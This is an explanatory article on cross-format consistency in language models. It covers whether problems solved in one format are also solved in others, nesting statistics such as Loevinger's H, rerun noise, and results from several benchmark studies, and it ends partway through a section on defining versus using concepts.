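# When a Model Solves a Problem in One Format but Not Another: Cross-Format Consistency and the Robustness of Reasoning

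## What does it mean to pose one problem in several formats?

Cross-format consistency is the degree to which a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) solves the same problems when they are posed in different ways. Researchers study it because tests seldom resemble everyday use. Many standard tests give a model four or five answers to choose from, while users ask questions in their own words, paste in a colleague's draft for checking, or hand over a whole task without saying which part is hard. If a model solves a problem in one format but not another, its test score is a less reliable guide to its everyday performance than it seems.

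### One problem in five forms

A print shop has one press and three jobs, which take 40, 25 and 55 minutes. The press needs 10 minutes of cleaning between one job and the next, and work starts at 9:00. The jobs take 120 minutes and the two cleanings take 20, so the last job finishes at 11:20. A tester can give a model this scheduling problem in at least five formats.

1. Free answer: the facts above, then "When does the last job finish?"
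2. Multiple choice: the same facts and question, then "Choose one: 11:00, 11:10, 11:20, 11:30."
3. Checking a proposed answer: the same facts, then "A colleague says the last job finishes at 11:30. Is that right?" (It is not. The colleague counted three cleanings.)
4. Writing a problem: "Write a problem about three jobs on one press, with cleaning between jobs, whose answer is 11:20."
5. A workplace task: the model gets the shop's inbox, the job sheet and the press manual, and the instruction "Reply to the customer who is sending a courier for all three jobs at 11:15." Nobody asks when the press will finish. A good reply warns the customer that the courier will come five minutes too early.

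These five share the same *item*, which is one underlying problem with one correct answer or standard of success. The *format* is how a tester poses the problem and how the model answers it. Problem-writing fits this definition a little loosely, because many problems have the answer 11:20 and any of them is acceptable, but the standard of success is still clear.

A *direct question* states the problem and asks for its solution, as the free-answer and multiple-choice forms do. An *open-ended setup*, such as the inbox task, leaves the model to work out what the problem is or what form a solution takes. Checking and problem-writing fall somewhere between, because the instruction is clear but the model has to give a verdict or a new problem instead of the solution.

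Researchers use "open-ended" in two senses. Often it means only that the tester has removed the answer options. *The Jumping Reasoning Curve?* (2025) uses "open-ended setup" this way for picture puzzles, and on one of them OpenAI's o1 model scored 61% with options and 1% without. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) also uses the word this way, for questions about images. The word can also describe the task itself, as in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which counts a request as open-ended if it reasonably allows several different answers of similar merit, as a request for a poem would. The print-shop question without its options is open-ended only in the first sense, since it has exactly one right answer, so "free-answer question" is a clearer name for it.

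The *solved set* is the items that a model gets right in a given format under a stated scoring rule. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counts an item as solved in a format when the model answers at least two of three rewordings correctly. *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026), a test built on real patients and their scans, rejects a correct multiple-choice answer if the model reached it by misreading the image. Both rules are defensible, and either would give a different solved set from a rule that scores only the chosen letter.

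*Nesting* means that if a model solves an item in the harder format, it also solves it in the easier one. When nesting holds, a model that can answer a question in free response can also answer it as multiple choice. A *nesting violation* is an item that the model solves in the supposedly harder format but fails in the supposedly easier one.

### Why anyone expects nesting

The expectation is reasonable because the method that solves the harder version also solves the easier ones, with a trivial step added at the end. Suppose a model can work out 11:20 unaided. Given four options, it can ignore them at first, do the same calculation, and pick the option that matches. Given a colleague's answer of 11:30, it can do the calculation again and compare the two.

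*Construction and Validation of the HeiQ*, which concerns a test of figure puzzles for people, describes two strategies that test-takers use. In "constructive matching", they work out the missing figure and then look for it among the options. In response elimination, they rule out implausible options without finding the rule. Elimination only helps when options are given, so test-takers should solve some items in multiple-choice format that they would not solve in free-answer format.

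*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) argues that, at least for difficult scientific problems, evaluating a candidate solution is conceptually easier for the same model than finding one, because the model can examine one concrete attempt instead of searching through possible approaches.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is Your Model Really A Good Math Reasoner?* that a model which really understands a problem should be able to handle various tasks about it. Their test set starts from school word problems, such as how many bolts of fibre a robe needs, and poses each as a problem to solve, as a question about whether the given facts are enough to solve it, as a proposed answer to judge, and as a faulty solution in which to find the first wrong step.

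As expected, average scores are usually higher when questions come with answer options. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compares 850 pairs of questions about the news, with five options in one version and none in the other. The chatbots got 86.9% right with options and 70 to 71% without. *Effects of response format on achievement and aptitude assessment results* (Breuer, Scherndl and Ortner, 2023) pools 102 studies of human testing and finds that scores were higher with options by about two thirds of a standard deviation.

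### Where the argument is weak

A solver that follows the recipe can get the easier version right, but a model may not follow it. A model that sees 11:30 among the options may settle on it, reason that three jobs mean three cleanings, and never do the sum it would have done without the options. A test-taker who eliminates options instead of solving the problem can also eliminate the right one.

The recipe also requires answers that can be compared at a glance, as clock times can. Two computer programs can look nothing alike and both be correct, so a model that has written a correct program must still find an input on which another program fails before it can show that the other is wrong. Being able to solve a problem therefore does not logically imply being able to refute someone else's wrong solution.

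Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, tested this with 324 programming contest problems, each paired with a contestant's subtly wrong program. The model had to produce an input that made the program fail. OpenAI's o3-mini, a strong model at the time, succeeded for 8.6% of the programs when prompted without examples, although its contest rating implied that it could solve about 49% of the problems. Because the 49% is estimated from ratings, we can't use it to identify which problems the model could solve but not refute wrong programs for. However, giving the model the correct program as well raised its success rate only to 9.3%, so the lack of a solution was not its main obstacle.

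Refuting involves a search of its own. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* supports this by comparing how well the same model judged whole solutions and specific errors that someone had already proposed. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of good cases from bad, the model scored 0.68 on whole solutions and 0.90 on proposed errors. Checking is much easier when the checker knows where to look, which an ordinary request to check a solution doesn't specify.

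Individual items show how the order can break, and how easily a scoring rule can make it seem to break. Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026), in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, had the same model solve school mathematics problems and locate the first wrong step in solutions written by others. GPT-4 solved a problem about counting somebody's good days in a month, but when checking the written solution it found a real mistake at step 5 and missed an earlier one at step 2. That looks like a real violation of the order, if finding the first error should be easier than solving the problem. On a problem about the tangent of 315 degrees, it described exactly the error that the human annotators had marked, but lost the point because it gave the wrong step number. In one of the cases that went the other way, GPT-4 got a sum about hours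 of meditation and yoga wrong, yet correctly judged a sound solution to be free of errors. Nesting permits this, but it is thin evidence of skill in checking, because a checker that approved everything would have passed the same item.

A model may sometimes solve the workplace form of a problem and fail on the bare question. This form seems the safest case for a fixed order of difficulty, because the model has to notice the scheduling problem and find the numbers in the job sheet before doing the same sum. But *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares plain puzzles with versions that wrap the same underlying problem in a richer description. Most models did worse on the wrapped versions, but some occasionally did better, possibly because the description supplied useful hints. For example, a model that forgets the cleaning time in a bare sum might remember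 it when it is also given the press manual.

Writing a problem is not obviously harder or easier than solving one. A model can write a problem with the answer 11:20 by starting from the answer and choosing job lengths to fit, without having to solve a problem somebody else has set. It can also solve every scheduling question it is given and still write one whose times do not add up. So anyone who predicts nesting has to argue for it separately for each pair of formats, saying which format is harder and how success in it would carry over to the other.

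### Equal averages, different items

Average scores cannot show whether nesting holds. Suppose two models each answer ten items, once as free-answer questions and once as multiple choice, and each scores 60% in both formats.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models, free answer | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | | |
| Model A, multiple choice | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | | |
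| Model B, multiple choice | | | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

Model A solves the same six items in both formats. Model B solves six items in the free-answer format but only two of those, items 5 and 6, in multiple choice. Its *transfer rate* from free answer to multiple choice, meaning the share of items solved in the first format that it also solves in the second, is therefore two in six. The other four items are nesting violations.

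If a model solves *a* of *n* items in one format and *b* in the other, the number it solves in both can be as high as the smaller of *a* and *b*, and as low as *a* + *b* − *n*, or zero if that is negative. For a model that solves six of ten items in each format, the overlap can be anything from two to six. Violations can also occur when the gap is in the expected direction. A model that solves eight of ten items with options and five without may still fail, with options, two of the five it solved without them.

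Real results can differ greatly from the nested case. Liu and colleagues built a corpus of 11,842 items, each posed as multiple choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank and free answer. GLM4-9B, a fairly small open model, solved 62.6% in its best format (true/false) and 24.8% in its worst (fill-in-the-blank). If its four solved sets had been nested, it would have solved 62.6% of items in at least one format and 24.8% in all four. The actual figures were 76.7% and 12.1%. It failed at least one other format on more than half of the items it solved as fill-in-the-blank. Luck accounts for part of this, since a model that guesses on true/false questions passes half of them even under the two-out-of-three rule.

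Six of the patient cases in Sharma and colleagues appear in both formats. Seven AI systems answered them, giving 42 matched pairs of verdicts. The systems passed 8 as multiple choice and 12 as free answers. Only 2 pairs passed in both formats, whereas all 8 would have if the free-answer passes had included every multiple-choice pass. The sample is small, six of the ten passes that came only in free-answer form belong to a single case about the neck, and the stricter rule for multiple choice probably reduced the number of passes in that format. But the stricter rule cannot explain the six pairs that passed only as multiple choice.

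Models with similar average scores can also make different errors. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), three leading models scored alike when checking other systems' work but shared only 16 to 21% of their errors.

### Early work, 2023 to 2024

The first studies in this line tested whether a model's answers agree with one another, using models that are now old. *Exposing and Addressing Cross-Task Inconsistency in Unified Vision-Language Models* (Maharana, Kamath and colleagues, 2023) studied models that handle both images and text. One model, Unified-IO XL, preferred a caption in which a cat was eating a rabbit, but answered "bird" when asked what the cat was eating.

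One test of cross-format consistency took a true description of an image and swapped one element, such as "keyboard" for "laptop". It then compared the probabilities the model assigned to the true and altered versions, once as captions and once as answers to a question. The model counted as consistent if it gave the higher probability to the same version in both formats, even if that version was wrong. Unified-IO XL answered 92% of the questions correctly but was consistent between captions and answers in only 69% of comparisons. Its consistency between captioning and generating images was 51%, about what chance would give.

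*Separating form and meaning* (Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes, 2023) draws on the philosopher Gottlob Frege's distinction between what an expression refers to and how it presents it. "The morning star" and "the evening star" present the same planet differently, and somebody who knows this should give the same answers about both. The study had ChatGPT itself translate the tasks between English and German or Chinese, then compared its answers to the two versions. The answers matched on 63 to 86% of items, depending on the task and the languages.

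A model can give different answers to the same question asked twice. A follow-up paper, *From Form(s) to Meaning* (Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes, 2024), measured this as a baseline and also tested rewordings within English. On questions about Olympic downhill medallists, GPT-3.5 gave the same answer 88.9% of the time when the question was unchanged and 61.5% of the time when the model had reworded it. GPT-3.5 answered well under half of these questions correctly in any version, so many of the matching answers were wrong names.

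Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) surveyed the field in *Consistency in Language Models* and found that researchers have not settled on one meaning of "consistency". The notion closest to this early work is what the survey calls semantic consistency, the idea that inputs that mean the same should get the same answer. By that standard, a model is perfectly consistent if it says the print shop's last job ends at 11:30 however the question is worded, even though that answer is wrong in every format.

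## How is nesting measured, and how much of its failure is chance?

Nesting, unlike agreement between answers, depends on which items the model got right in each format. Suppose a model answers 200 items once in each of two formats, A and B. It solves 100 in A and 130 in B, so A is the harder format. It solves 85 of the items in both formats.

| | Solved in B | Failed in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
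| Solved in A | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Failed in A | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| Total | 130 | 70 | 200 |

The 15 items solved only in A (7.5% of the test) violate nesting, while the 45 solved only in B are compatible with it.

### Summarising the table

The transfer rate from A to B is 85 out of 100, or 85%. From B to A it is 85 out of 130, or 65%. Even perfect nesting would raise the second rate only to 77%, because the model solved 30 more items in B than in A. If success in one format were independent of success in the other, the transfer rate from A to B would be 65%, the share of all items the model solves in B. The observed 85% is 20 points above that baseline and 15 points below the 100% that perfect nesting would give.

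The Jaccard overlap is the number of items solved in both formats divided by the number solved in at least one, here 85/145, or 0.59. It is useful for comparing many pairs of formats, but it does not distinguish the 15 violations from the 45 harmless items. If the model had solved 100 items in each format and 74 in both, the overlap would still be 0.59, but there would be 26 violations instead of 15.

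The idea of nesting is much older than language models. In the 1940s, the social scientist Louis Guttman studied sets of survey questions that range from easy to hard to agree with. For example, somebody who would accept immigrants as next-door neighbours should also accept them as residents of the country. If every "yes" implies a "yes" to all the easier questions, the questions form a Guttman scale, and you can work out which questions a person agreed to from the number of yeses alone. Arithmetic skills can also form a Guttman scale, since a child who can do long division can usually add. In a format study, the items take the place of the people and the formats take the place of the questions.

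Perfect Guttman scales are rare, so Guttman also needed a measure of how close the data come to one. He used one minus the fraction of entries that are errors. Our table has 15 errors in 400 entries (200 items in two formats), which gives 0.96. Two unrelated formats with the same totals would score 0.91, so 0.96 is weaker evidence of nesting than it seems.

The psychologist Jane Loevinger proposed a coefficient, H, that takes this baseline into account. If the two formats were unrelated, we would expect 100 × 70/200 = 35 violations. H is one minus the ratio of observed to expected violations:

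H = 1 − 15/35 = 0.57

H is 1 when there are no violations, 0 when there are as many as unrelated formats would produce, and negative when there are more. It also measures how far the overlap has moved from the value expected for unrelated formats (65) toward the value under nesting (100). Here the overlap is 85, which is 57% of the way, so H is 0.57.

McNemar's test, the usual test for paired yes/no results, checks whether success rates differ between formats but does not measure nesting. It uses only the 15 items solved in A alone and the 45 solved in B alone, and tests whether so uneven a split is plausible if each of these items was equally likely to fall on either side. The statistic is (45 − 15)²/(45 + 15) = 15, with a p-value of about 0.0001, so the success rates do differ. With the same totals, perfect nesting would give a split of 0 to 30 and a statistic of 30, while unrelated formats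 would give 35 to 65 and a statistic of 9. Both are significant, so a significant result is not evidence of nesting. A split of 15 to 15 gives a statistic of zero but still contains 15 violations. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) applies the closely related sign test to pairs of models, where the goal is to compare success rates.

### How chance produces violations

The statistics above treat every result as fixed, but a model may solve an item on one run and fail it on the next. Let *a* be the probability that the model solves a given item in format A, and *b* the probability that it solves the same item in format B. Nesting then means that *b* is at least as large as *a* for every item.

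Even when B is the easier format for every item, single runs produce violations of nesting by chance. If a model solves an item with probability *a* in A and *b* in B, and the runs are independent, it solves the item in A and fails it in B with probability *a*(1 − *b*). For *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.8, that is 0.7 × 0.2, or 14%. A test of 200 such items would show about 28 violations.

There is a limit to how many violations chance can produce in this way. Since *b* is at least *a*, the chance of failing in B is at most the chance of failing in A, so

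*a*(1 − *b*) ≤ *a*(1 − *a*).

The right-hand side is the probability that the model solves the item in one run of A and fails it in another run of A. By the same reasoning,

*a*(1 − *b*) ≤ *b*(1 − *b*),

which is the corresponding probability for two runs of B. We can call the average of this quantity over all items the *one-way rerun loss* of a format. It is the share of all items that the model solves in one run and fails in the next. In the example the losses are 21% for A and 16% for B, and the 14% of violations is below both.

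The inequalities also hold when averaged over items. So if nesting holds in the probabilities, meaning the model is at least as likely to solve each item in the easier format as in the harder one, the expected share of violations cannot exceed the rerun loss of either format. If that share exceeds the smaller of the two losses, some items really are harder for the model in the supposedly easier format.

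The average excess also gives a lower bound on the share of items for which nesting fails. For a single item, the excess is the violation probability minus B's rerun loss, which equals (*a* − *b*)(1 − *b*). This is zero or negative if nesting holds and at most 1 if it fails.

Passing this check does not establish nesting. Suppose the model solves half of the items with probability 0.6 in A and 0.5 in B, and the other half with probability 0.5 in A and 0.8 in B. Violations average 20%, while the rerun losses are 24.5% for A and 20.5% for B. The violations are within the limit even though half of the items are in the wrong order, with a higher probability in A than in B.

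Without reruns, we can only say that chance accounts for a violation rate of at most 25%, which it reaches when a model solves every item half the time. A violation rate of 30% on a large test would therefore be enough to rule out nesting, but a rate of 7.5% would not.

### Rerunning the easier format

Running B again tests the 15 violations. In the first run of B, the model failed 70 items, 15 of which it solved in A. If nesting holds, a second attempt in B, the easier format, should solve at least as many of those 70 items, on average, as an attempt in A.

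Suppose the second run of B solves 5 of the 70 items that B failed the first time, including 2 of the 15 that A solved. Then A alone solved 13 of the 70, and the second run of B alone solved 3. If both were equally good at solving these items, a split at least this favourable to A would occur about 1% of the time. A's excess is 10 items, or 5% of the test, with a standard error (the typical error from having only 200 items) of about 2 percentage points. Our best estimate would be that nesting really fails for at least 10 of the 200 items.

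Now suppose the second run of B solves 12 of the 70 problems, including 5 of the 15 that A solved. A then solves 10 problems that the second run misses, and the second run solves 7 that A misses. If the two were equally likely to solve these problems, a split at least this favourable to A would occur about 31% of the time, so the same 15 violations would be unremarkable.

This is another sign test, but it compares A with a second run of B on the items that B's first run failed, which makes it relevant to nesting.

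### How much do results change between runs?

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 99 recent programming problems to 16 models, five times each with each of two prompts, and submitted all 15,840 programs to an automatic judge. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. With the more detailed prompt, the one-way rerun loss ranged from 1.1% for Qwen-Turbo to 8.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and was around 5% for a typical model.

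Whether chance could explain the violations in the worked table depends on which of these models produced them. The 7.5% violation rate has a standard error of 1.9 points. For a model as steady as Qwen-Turbo, the violations would exceed the rerun loss by more than three standard errors, which would be hard to attribute to chance. For a typical model, the excess would be 2.4 points, a little over one standard error, and reaching two standard errors would take roughly 800 items with one rerun of each. For a model as variable as Gemini 2.5 Flash, there would be no excess. These noise levels were measured elsewhere, so a proper test would rerun the same 200 items under the same settings.

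The measurements also show what value of H to expect when two solved sets differ only by chance. Between two runs of a single format, H equals the intraclass correlation, which measures how much of the variation in results comes from lasting differences between items. Zhou and colleagues found values from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74. So H = 0.57 between two formats should be compared with about 0.74, not 1.

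Noise can be considerably higher than this. Wang's "prediction variance" is the same quantity as the one-way rerun loss. He fits a simple curve to the spread of item probabilities, which implies a loss of about half of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's average success rate. By this rule, the loss at format B's 65% success rate would be 11.4%, and all 15 violations could easily be chance. But the rule also gives a loss of about 12% for GPT-4.1 on the programming problems, where the measured loss was 5.5%.

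Part of the discrepancy probably comes from temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. The programming study used a temperature of 0.3. Wang found that the noise from repeated answers tends to outweigh the noise from the choice of questions at temperatures of 0.7 to 1, but that the noise from the choice of questions was larger on one coding test at 0.2.

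Results still vary between runs when the temperature is set to zero. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of models that build websites, ran each coding model in two set-ups that differed only in what happened after a failed first attempt, so the first attempts should have matched. At temperature zero, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) still switched between pass and fail for one model, and 104 of 820 (12.7%) for another. These figures count switches in both directions, so the share of tasks that went from pass to fail is about half as large.

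Newer models are not always more consistent across repeated runs. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) includes 25 solvable engineering problems that each model attempted three times. GPT-6-Astra solved all 25 every time. GPT-6-Sol solved 24 at least once but only 16 every time, so 8 had mixed results. If we pick two of the three runs at random, the model has a one in three chance of solving a mixed problem in the first and failing it in the second. The estimated one-way loss is therefore 8/25 × 1/3, or 10.7%.

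Results may vary even more between runs on long tasks. In *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents (models that carry out a programming task over many steps), GLM-5.1 attempted each of 32 scenarios five times. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. The one-way loss was between 10% and 15%, depending on how passes and failures were split within those 16.

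| Test | Model | Repetition | One-way rerun loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming problems (Zhou and colleagues) | 16 models | 99 problems, five runs | 1.1% to 8.7% |
| Website building (*WatchPoint*) | M2.7 | 980 tasks, two runs | about 5.8% |
| Website building (*WatchPoint*) | GLM-5 | 820 tasks, two runs | about 6.3% |
| Engineering problems (*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*) | GPT-6-Astra | 25 problems, three runs | 0% observed |
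| Engineering problems (*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*) | GPT-6-Sol | 25 problems, three runs | 10.7% |
| Coding scenarios (*AgentLens*) | GLM-5.1 | 32 scenarios, five runs | 10% to 15% |

A model's average score can stay steady while the items it solves change from run to run, so a steady average cannot replace this kind of measurement. With 200 items and a one-way loss of 5%, about ten items switch from solved to failed between runs and about ten switch the other way, yet the score typically differs from its long-run average by only 1.6 points. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests models that operate particle physics software, ran ten models through its whole suite five times, and no model's number of passes on the 28 main tasks varied by more than three. These totals were steady enough to show that the gap between writing the software's own syntax and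 filling in a structured form was not run-to-run noise, but they do not show which tasks a model could do in one form and not the other.

Sometimes the average also changes between runs. In *When Elo Lies* (2026), the model MiniMax-M2 attempted the same eight programming contests three times. Its rating fell from 1832 in the first run to 1503 in the second because it solved a different subset of the problems.

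### Two earlier tests of nesting

*Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) showed the need for a noise baseline. It tested whether a large version of BERT, an early language model, gets right everything that a smaller version does. In a simple comparison on one language task, the large version was worse than the next size down on 4.5% of items and better on 7%. But two copies of the smaller version that differed only in the random seed of their final training also disagreed on about 8% of items, or roughly 4% in each direction, so noise could account for almost all of the items on which the large version did worse.

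They trained 50 copies of each size and compared average success on every item. For a baseline, they mixed large and small models in equal numbers into two groups, so that any difference between the groups was due to chance. The large version trailed the smallest by at least 40 percentage points on 4.2% of items, compared with 0.35% in the baseline. The difference, nearly 4% of items, is a lower bound on the share of real violations. For the large version against the next size down, the bound was 1.2%. Some of these items had wrong or debatable answer keys, but others did not. Nesting therefore did fail, though on far fewer items than the simple comparison suggested.

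Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, tested nesting with pairs of easy and hard questions. An easy question might ask how many bedrooms there are in two houses with three bedrooms each. The hard question added a step, such as counting the windows when every bedroom has two. Their "consistency score" is the expected share of correct answers to hard questions that are matched by a correct answer to the paired easy question. It is calculated from the model's probability of solving each question, assuming independent attempts. GPT-4 Turbo scored 92.2% on average and 88.1% on programming.

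We can't tell from the score alone whether the missing 12% on programming reflects real violations or chance. A model that solved every easy question 88% of the time, and every hard one less often, would also score 88%, with no pair in the wrong order. GPT-4 Turbo solved 80.8% of the hard programming questions, so its score implies violations on about 9.6% of pairs in single runs. Its 85.5% success rate on the easy questions is compatible with a rerun loss anywhere from zero to 12.4%. Whether the violations exceed chance depends on the success probabilities for individual questions, which can't be recovered from the average.

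### One model in four formats

Liu and colleagues offer the most direct data on nesting across formats. They started with 80,694 multiple-choice questions from six English and Chinese test collections and kept a question only if at least three of four language models judged that it would still have a single, gradable answer without its options. After rewriting and further checks, 11,842 items remained. Each item had three wordings in each of the four formats, making 142,104 questions in total. The researchers set aside 2,366 of the items for testing.

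They apply their two-out-of-three rule to each format and report the share of items solved in at least one format, the share solved in all four, and the second share divided by the first, which they call cross-format robustness. They designed the measure to judge the effects of training on several formats, but the useful results here are those for the starting model, GLM4-9B, before that training. It solved 47.7% of the items as multiple choice, 62.6% as true/false, 24.8% as fill-in-the-blank and 26.6% as free answers.

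From those four success rates, we can calculate what the combined scores would be if the solved sets were perfectly nested, and what they would be if success in one format were unrelated to success in another.

| | If nested | Observed | If unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved in at least one format | 0.626 | 0.767 | 0.892 |
| Solved in all four | 0.248 | 0.121 | 0.020 |
| Ratio | 0.396 | 0.158 | 0.022 |

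The any-format score is 0.14 above the best single format. With more than 2,000 test items, the sampling error is under one percentage point, so the observed sets are not perfectly nested. But the formats are far from independent, since the model solved about six times as many items in all four as would be expected if they were. On a scale like H, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means nested, the any-format score is 0.47 and the all-format score is 0.44.

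With these success rates, even perfect nesting would give a ratio of only 0.396, because true/false questions are so much easier to get right than the others. The ratio of 0.158 therefore doesn't mean that the model loses 84% of what it knows when the format changes.

True/false items are easier partly because guessing alone passes half of them. On four-option multiple-choice questions, a model that guesses afresh for each wording passes with probability 10/64, or 0.16. So a model that knows nothing, and never solves the other two formats, still has an any-format score of 1 − (0.5 × 0.84), or 0.58. If it makes the same guess on all three wordings, the score is 0.63. Some of the source questions have ten options, which lowers the figure somewhat, but a model can still score well above one half without any knowledge. Guessing also produces violations. A model that guesses afresh each time solves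 about 8% of items as multiple choice and fails them as true/false.

Rerunning the test would detect only some of this luck. If a model guesses "true" every time it sees the same doubtful statement, the rerun loss for that item is zero. This is a good reason to use several wordings, as Liu and colleagues do, especially when some statements are true and others false. The two-out-of-three rule also reduces ordinary noise. A model that gets each wording right with probability 0.8 passes the format with probability 0.90, and its one-way loss falls from 16% to 9%.

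The low all-format score is harder to explain by guessing, because guessing can only add successes. For 12.7% of the items, GLM4-9B succeeded in the hardest format, fill-in-the-blank, but failed in at least one of the three easier formats. Each such failure is a violation against the easier format, and by the noise bound, chance can account for no more violations against each format than the rerun loss of fill-in-the-blank. For chance to explain all of these items, that loss would have to be at least 4.2%, a third of 12.7%.

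A loss of 4.2% is quite possible, since the typical model in the programming study lost about 5%. Rerunning the fill-in-the-blank questions under the same two-out-of-three rule would show the actual loss. If it were clearly below 4.2%, chance could not explain all of the violations.

Errors in the test also matter at this scale. On a sample of 200 responses, the automatic scores agreed with human markers 95.3% of the time. In 91.7% of ratings, human raters judged that the rewriting had preserved the intended answer. If the true/false version of an item has the wrong answer key, a model that always answers it correctly will be marked wrong in every run, and the result will look exactly like format dependence.

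For comparison, the ratio was 0.289 for the larger GLM4-32B, 0.100 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.207 for Llama-3.1-70B, all without the extra training. The larger models look more consistent, but part of the improvement may reflect better scores in the hard formats, because the highest ratio a model can reach depends on its success rates.

### Several models in one format

Solved sets also fail to nest when the format stays the same and the model changes. For *PUZZLING-BENCH*, Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 23,777 puzzles from a website where people set riddles, ciphers and logic problems for one another. They gave nine models the same 255 puzzles, all as free-answer questions. Every model returned an answer without a technical failure on 193 of these.

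GPT-6.1 Sol solved 148 of the 193 puzzles and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 139, with 127 in common. The weaker model therefore solved 12 puzzles, or 6.2%, that the stronger one failed. Unrelated models with the same scores would have produced about 32 such puzzles, so H is 0.63. Newer models also failed some puzzles that their predecessors had solved. Opus 5.5 solved 112 of the 127 that Opus 4.8 had solved, and GPT-6.1 Sol solved 118 of the 131 that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved.

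Sharma and colleagues also ran GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 a second time with the hints removed, to measure how much hints help. More than 200 of the puzzles had no hints, so their prompts were identical in both runs. Each model's accuracy on these puzzles changed by at most 1.4 points, but 9 to 13 puzzles switched between solved and failed in each direction, a one-way loss of 4% to 6%. A second run of GPT-6.1 Sol would have solved about as many of the puzzles it first failed as Opus 5.5 did, so the 12 puzzles are weak evidence that Opus 5.5 can solve anything GPT-6.1 Sol cannot.

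Opus 4.8 is a better candidate, since it solved 18 of the puzzles that GPT-6.1 Sol failed, or 9.3% of the set. That is 3 to 5 percentage points above the rerun loss, with a standard error of 2 to 3 points. The case is weaker because the analysis picked Opus 4.8 from the eight other models for adding the most puzzles, which favours a lucky run, and because Opus 4.8 used different software with no limit on its reasoning. All nine models together solved 91% of the set, against 77% for GPT-6.1 Sol alone. However, nine runs of GPT-6.1 Sol would also have solved more puzzles than a single run did, and only the gain beyond that would show that the models have different abilities.

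## Does a model use in an open-ended task what it gets right when asked directly?

In a task like the print-shop inbox, a model that can do the sum still has to notice that the customer's message requires it. Experiments on this step differ in how much the prompt tells the model. In some, the prompt names the concept the model must use. In others, the prompt leaves the concept out, or gives a whole assignment with no hint about which part is difficult.

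Most of these experiments measure how often success on the direct question transfers to the less direct task. A low transfer rate is compatible with nesting, but it undermines the common inference that a model with good scores on direct questions will do good work on tasks that need the same knowledge.

### Defining a concept and then using it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as analogy, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models then had to use each concept in three ways. For classification, they judged whether an example fit the concept. For generation, they wrote an example under given constraints, such as a game where a particular player has a dominant strategy. For editing, they changed an example so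 that it did or did not fit the concept, for instance by filling in the missing section of a haiku. Every prompt named the concept, so these tasks were still close to asking about it directly.

The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The *potemkin rate* is the share of later questions that a model got wrong about concepts it had defined correctly. (The name comes from Potemkin villages, facades built to look like real settlements.) Classification is a yes/no task, so the researchers doubled the error rate there to make 0 mean no errors and 1 the rate expected from guessing.

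| Model | Classification, potemkin rate | Classification, share wrong | Generation, potemkin rate | Editing, potemkin rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
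| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Overall | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A critical LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the doubling inflates the results, and halves all three sets of rates to undo it. Halving is right for classification but probably wrong for the other two tasks, because the paper's caption mentions scaling only for classification. The published standard errors support this reading. Each model wrote 32 examples, about 30 of them for concepts it had defined correctly. An error rate of 0.38 on 30 answers has a standard error of 0.09, which is the figure the paper gives for GPT-4o. If 0.38 were a doubled rate of 0.19, the standard error would be 0.14. So the models got roughly 28% of the classifications wrong and 40% of the generated and edited examples.

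The condition "for concepts that the model defined correctly" has very little effect here because only about 13 of the 224 definitions were wrong. The potemkin rate is therefore almost the same as the plain error rate on the later tasks. It shows that using these concepts was much harder for the models than defining them. There are too few failed definitions to tell whether models use a concept better when they can define it.

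### The keystone argument

Mancoridis and colleagues use these errors to question whether exams written for people can test models at all. An exam covers only a tiny part of its subject, but they argue that it works for people because people misunderstand concepts in a few regular ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and asking them to define a haiku will reveal the mistake.

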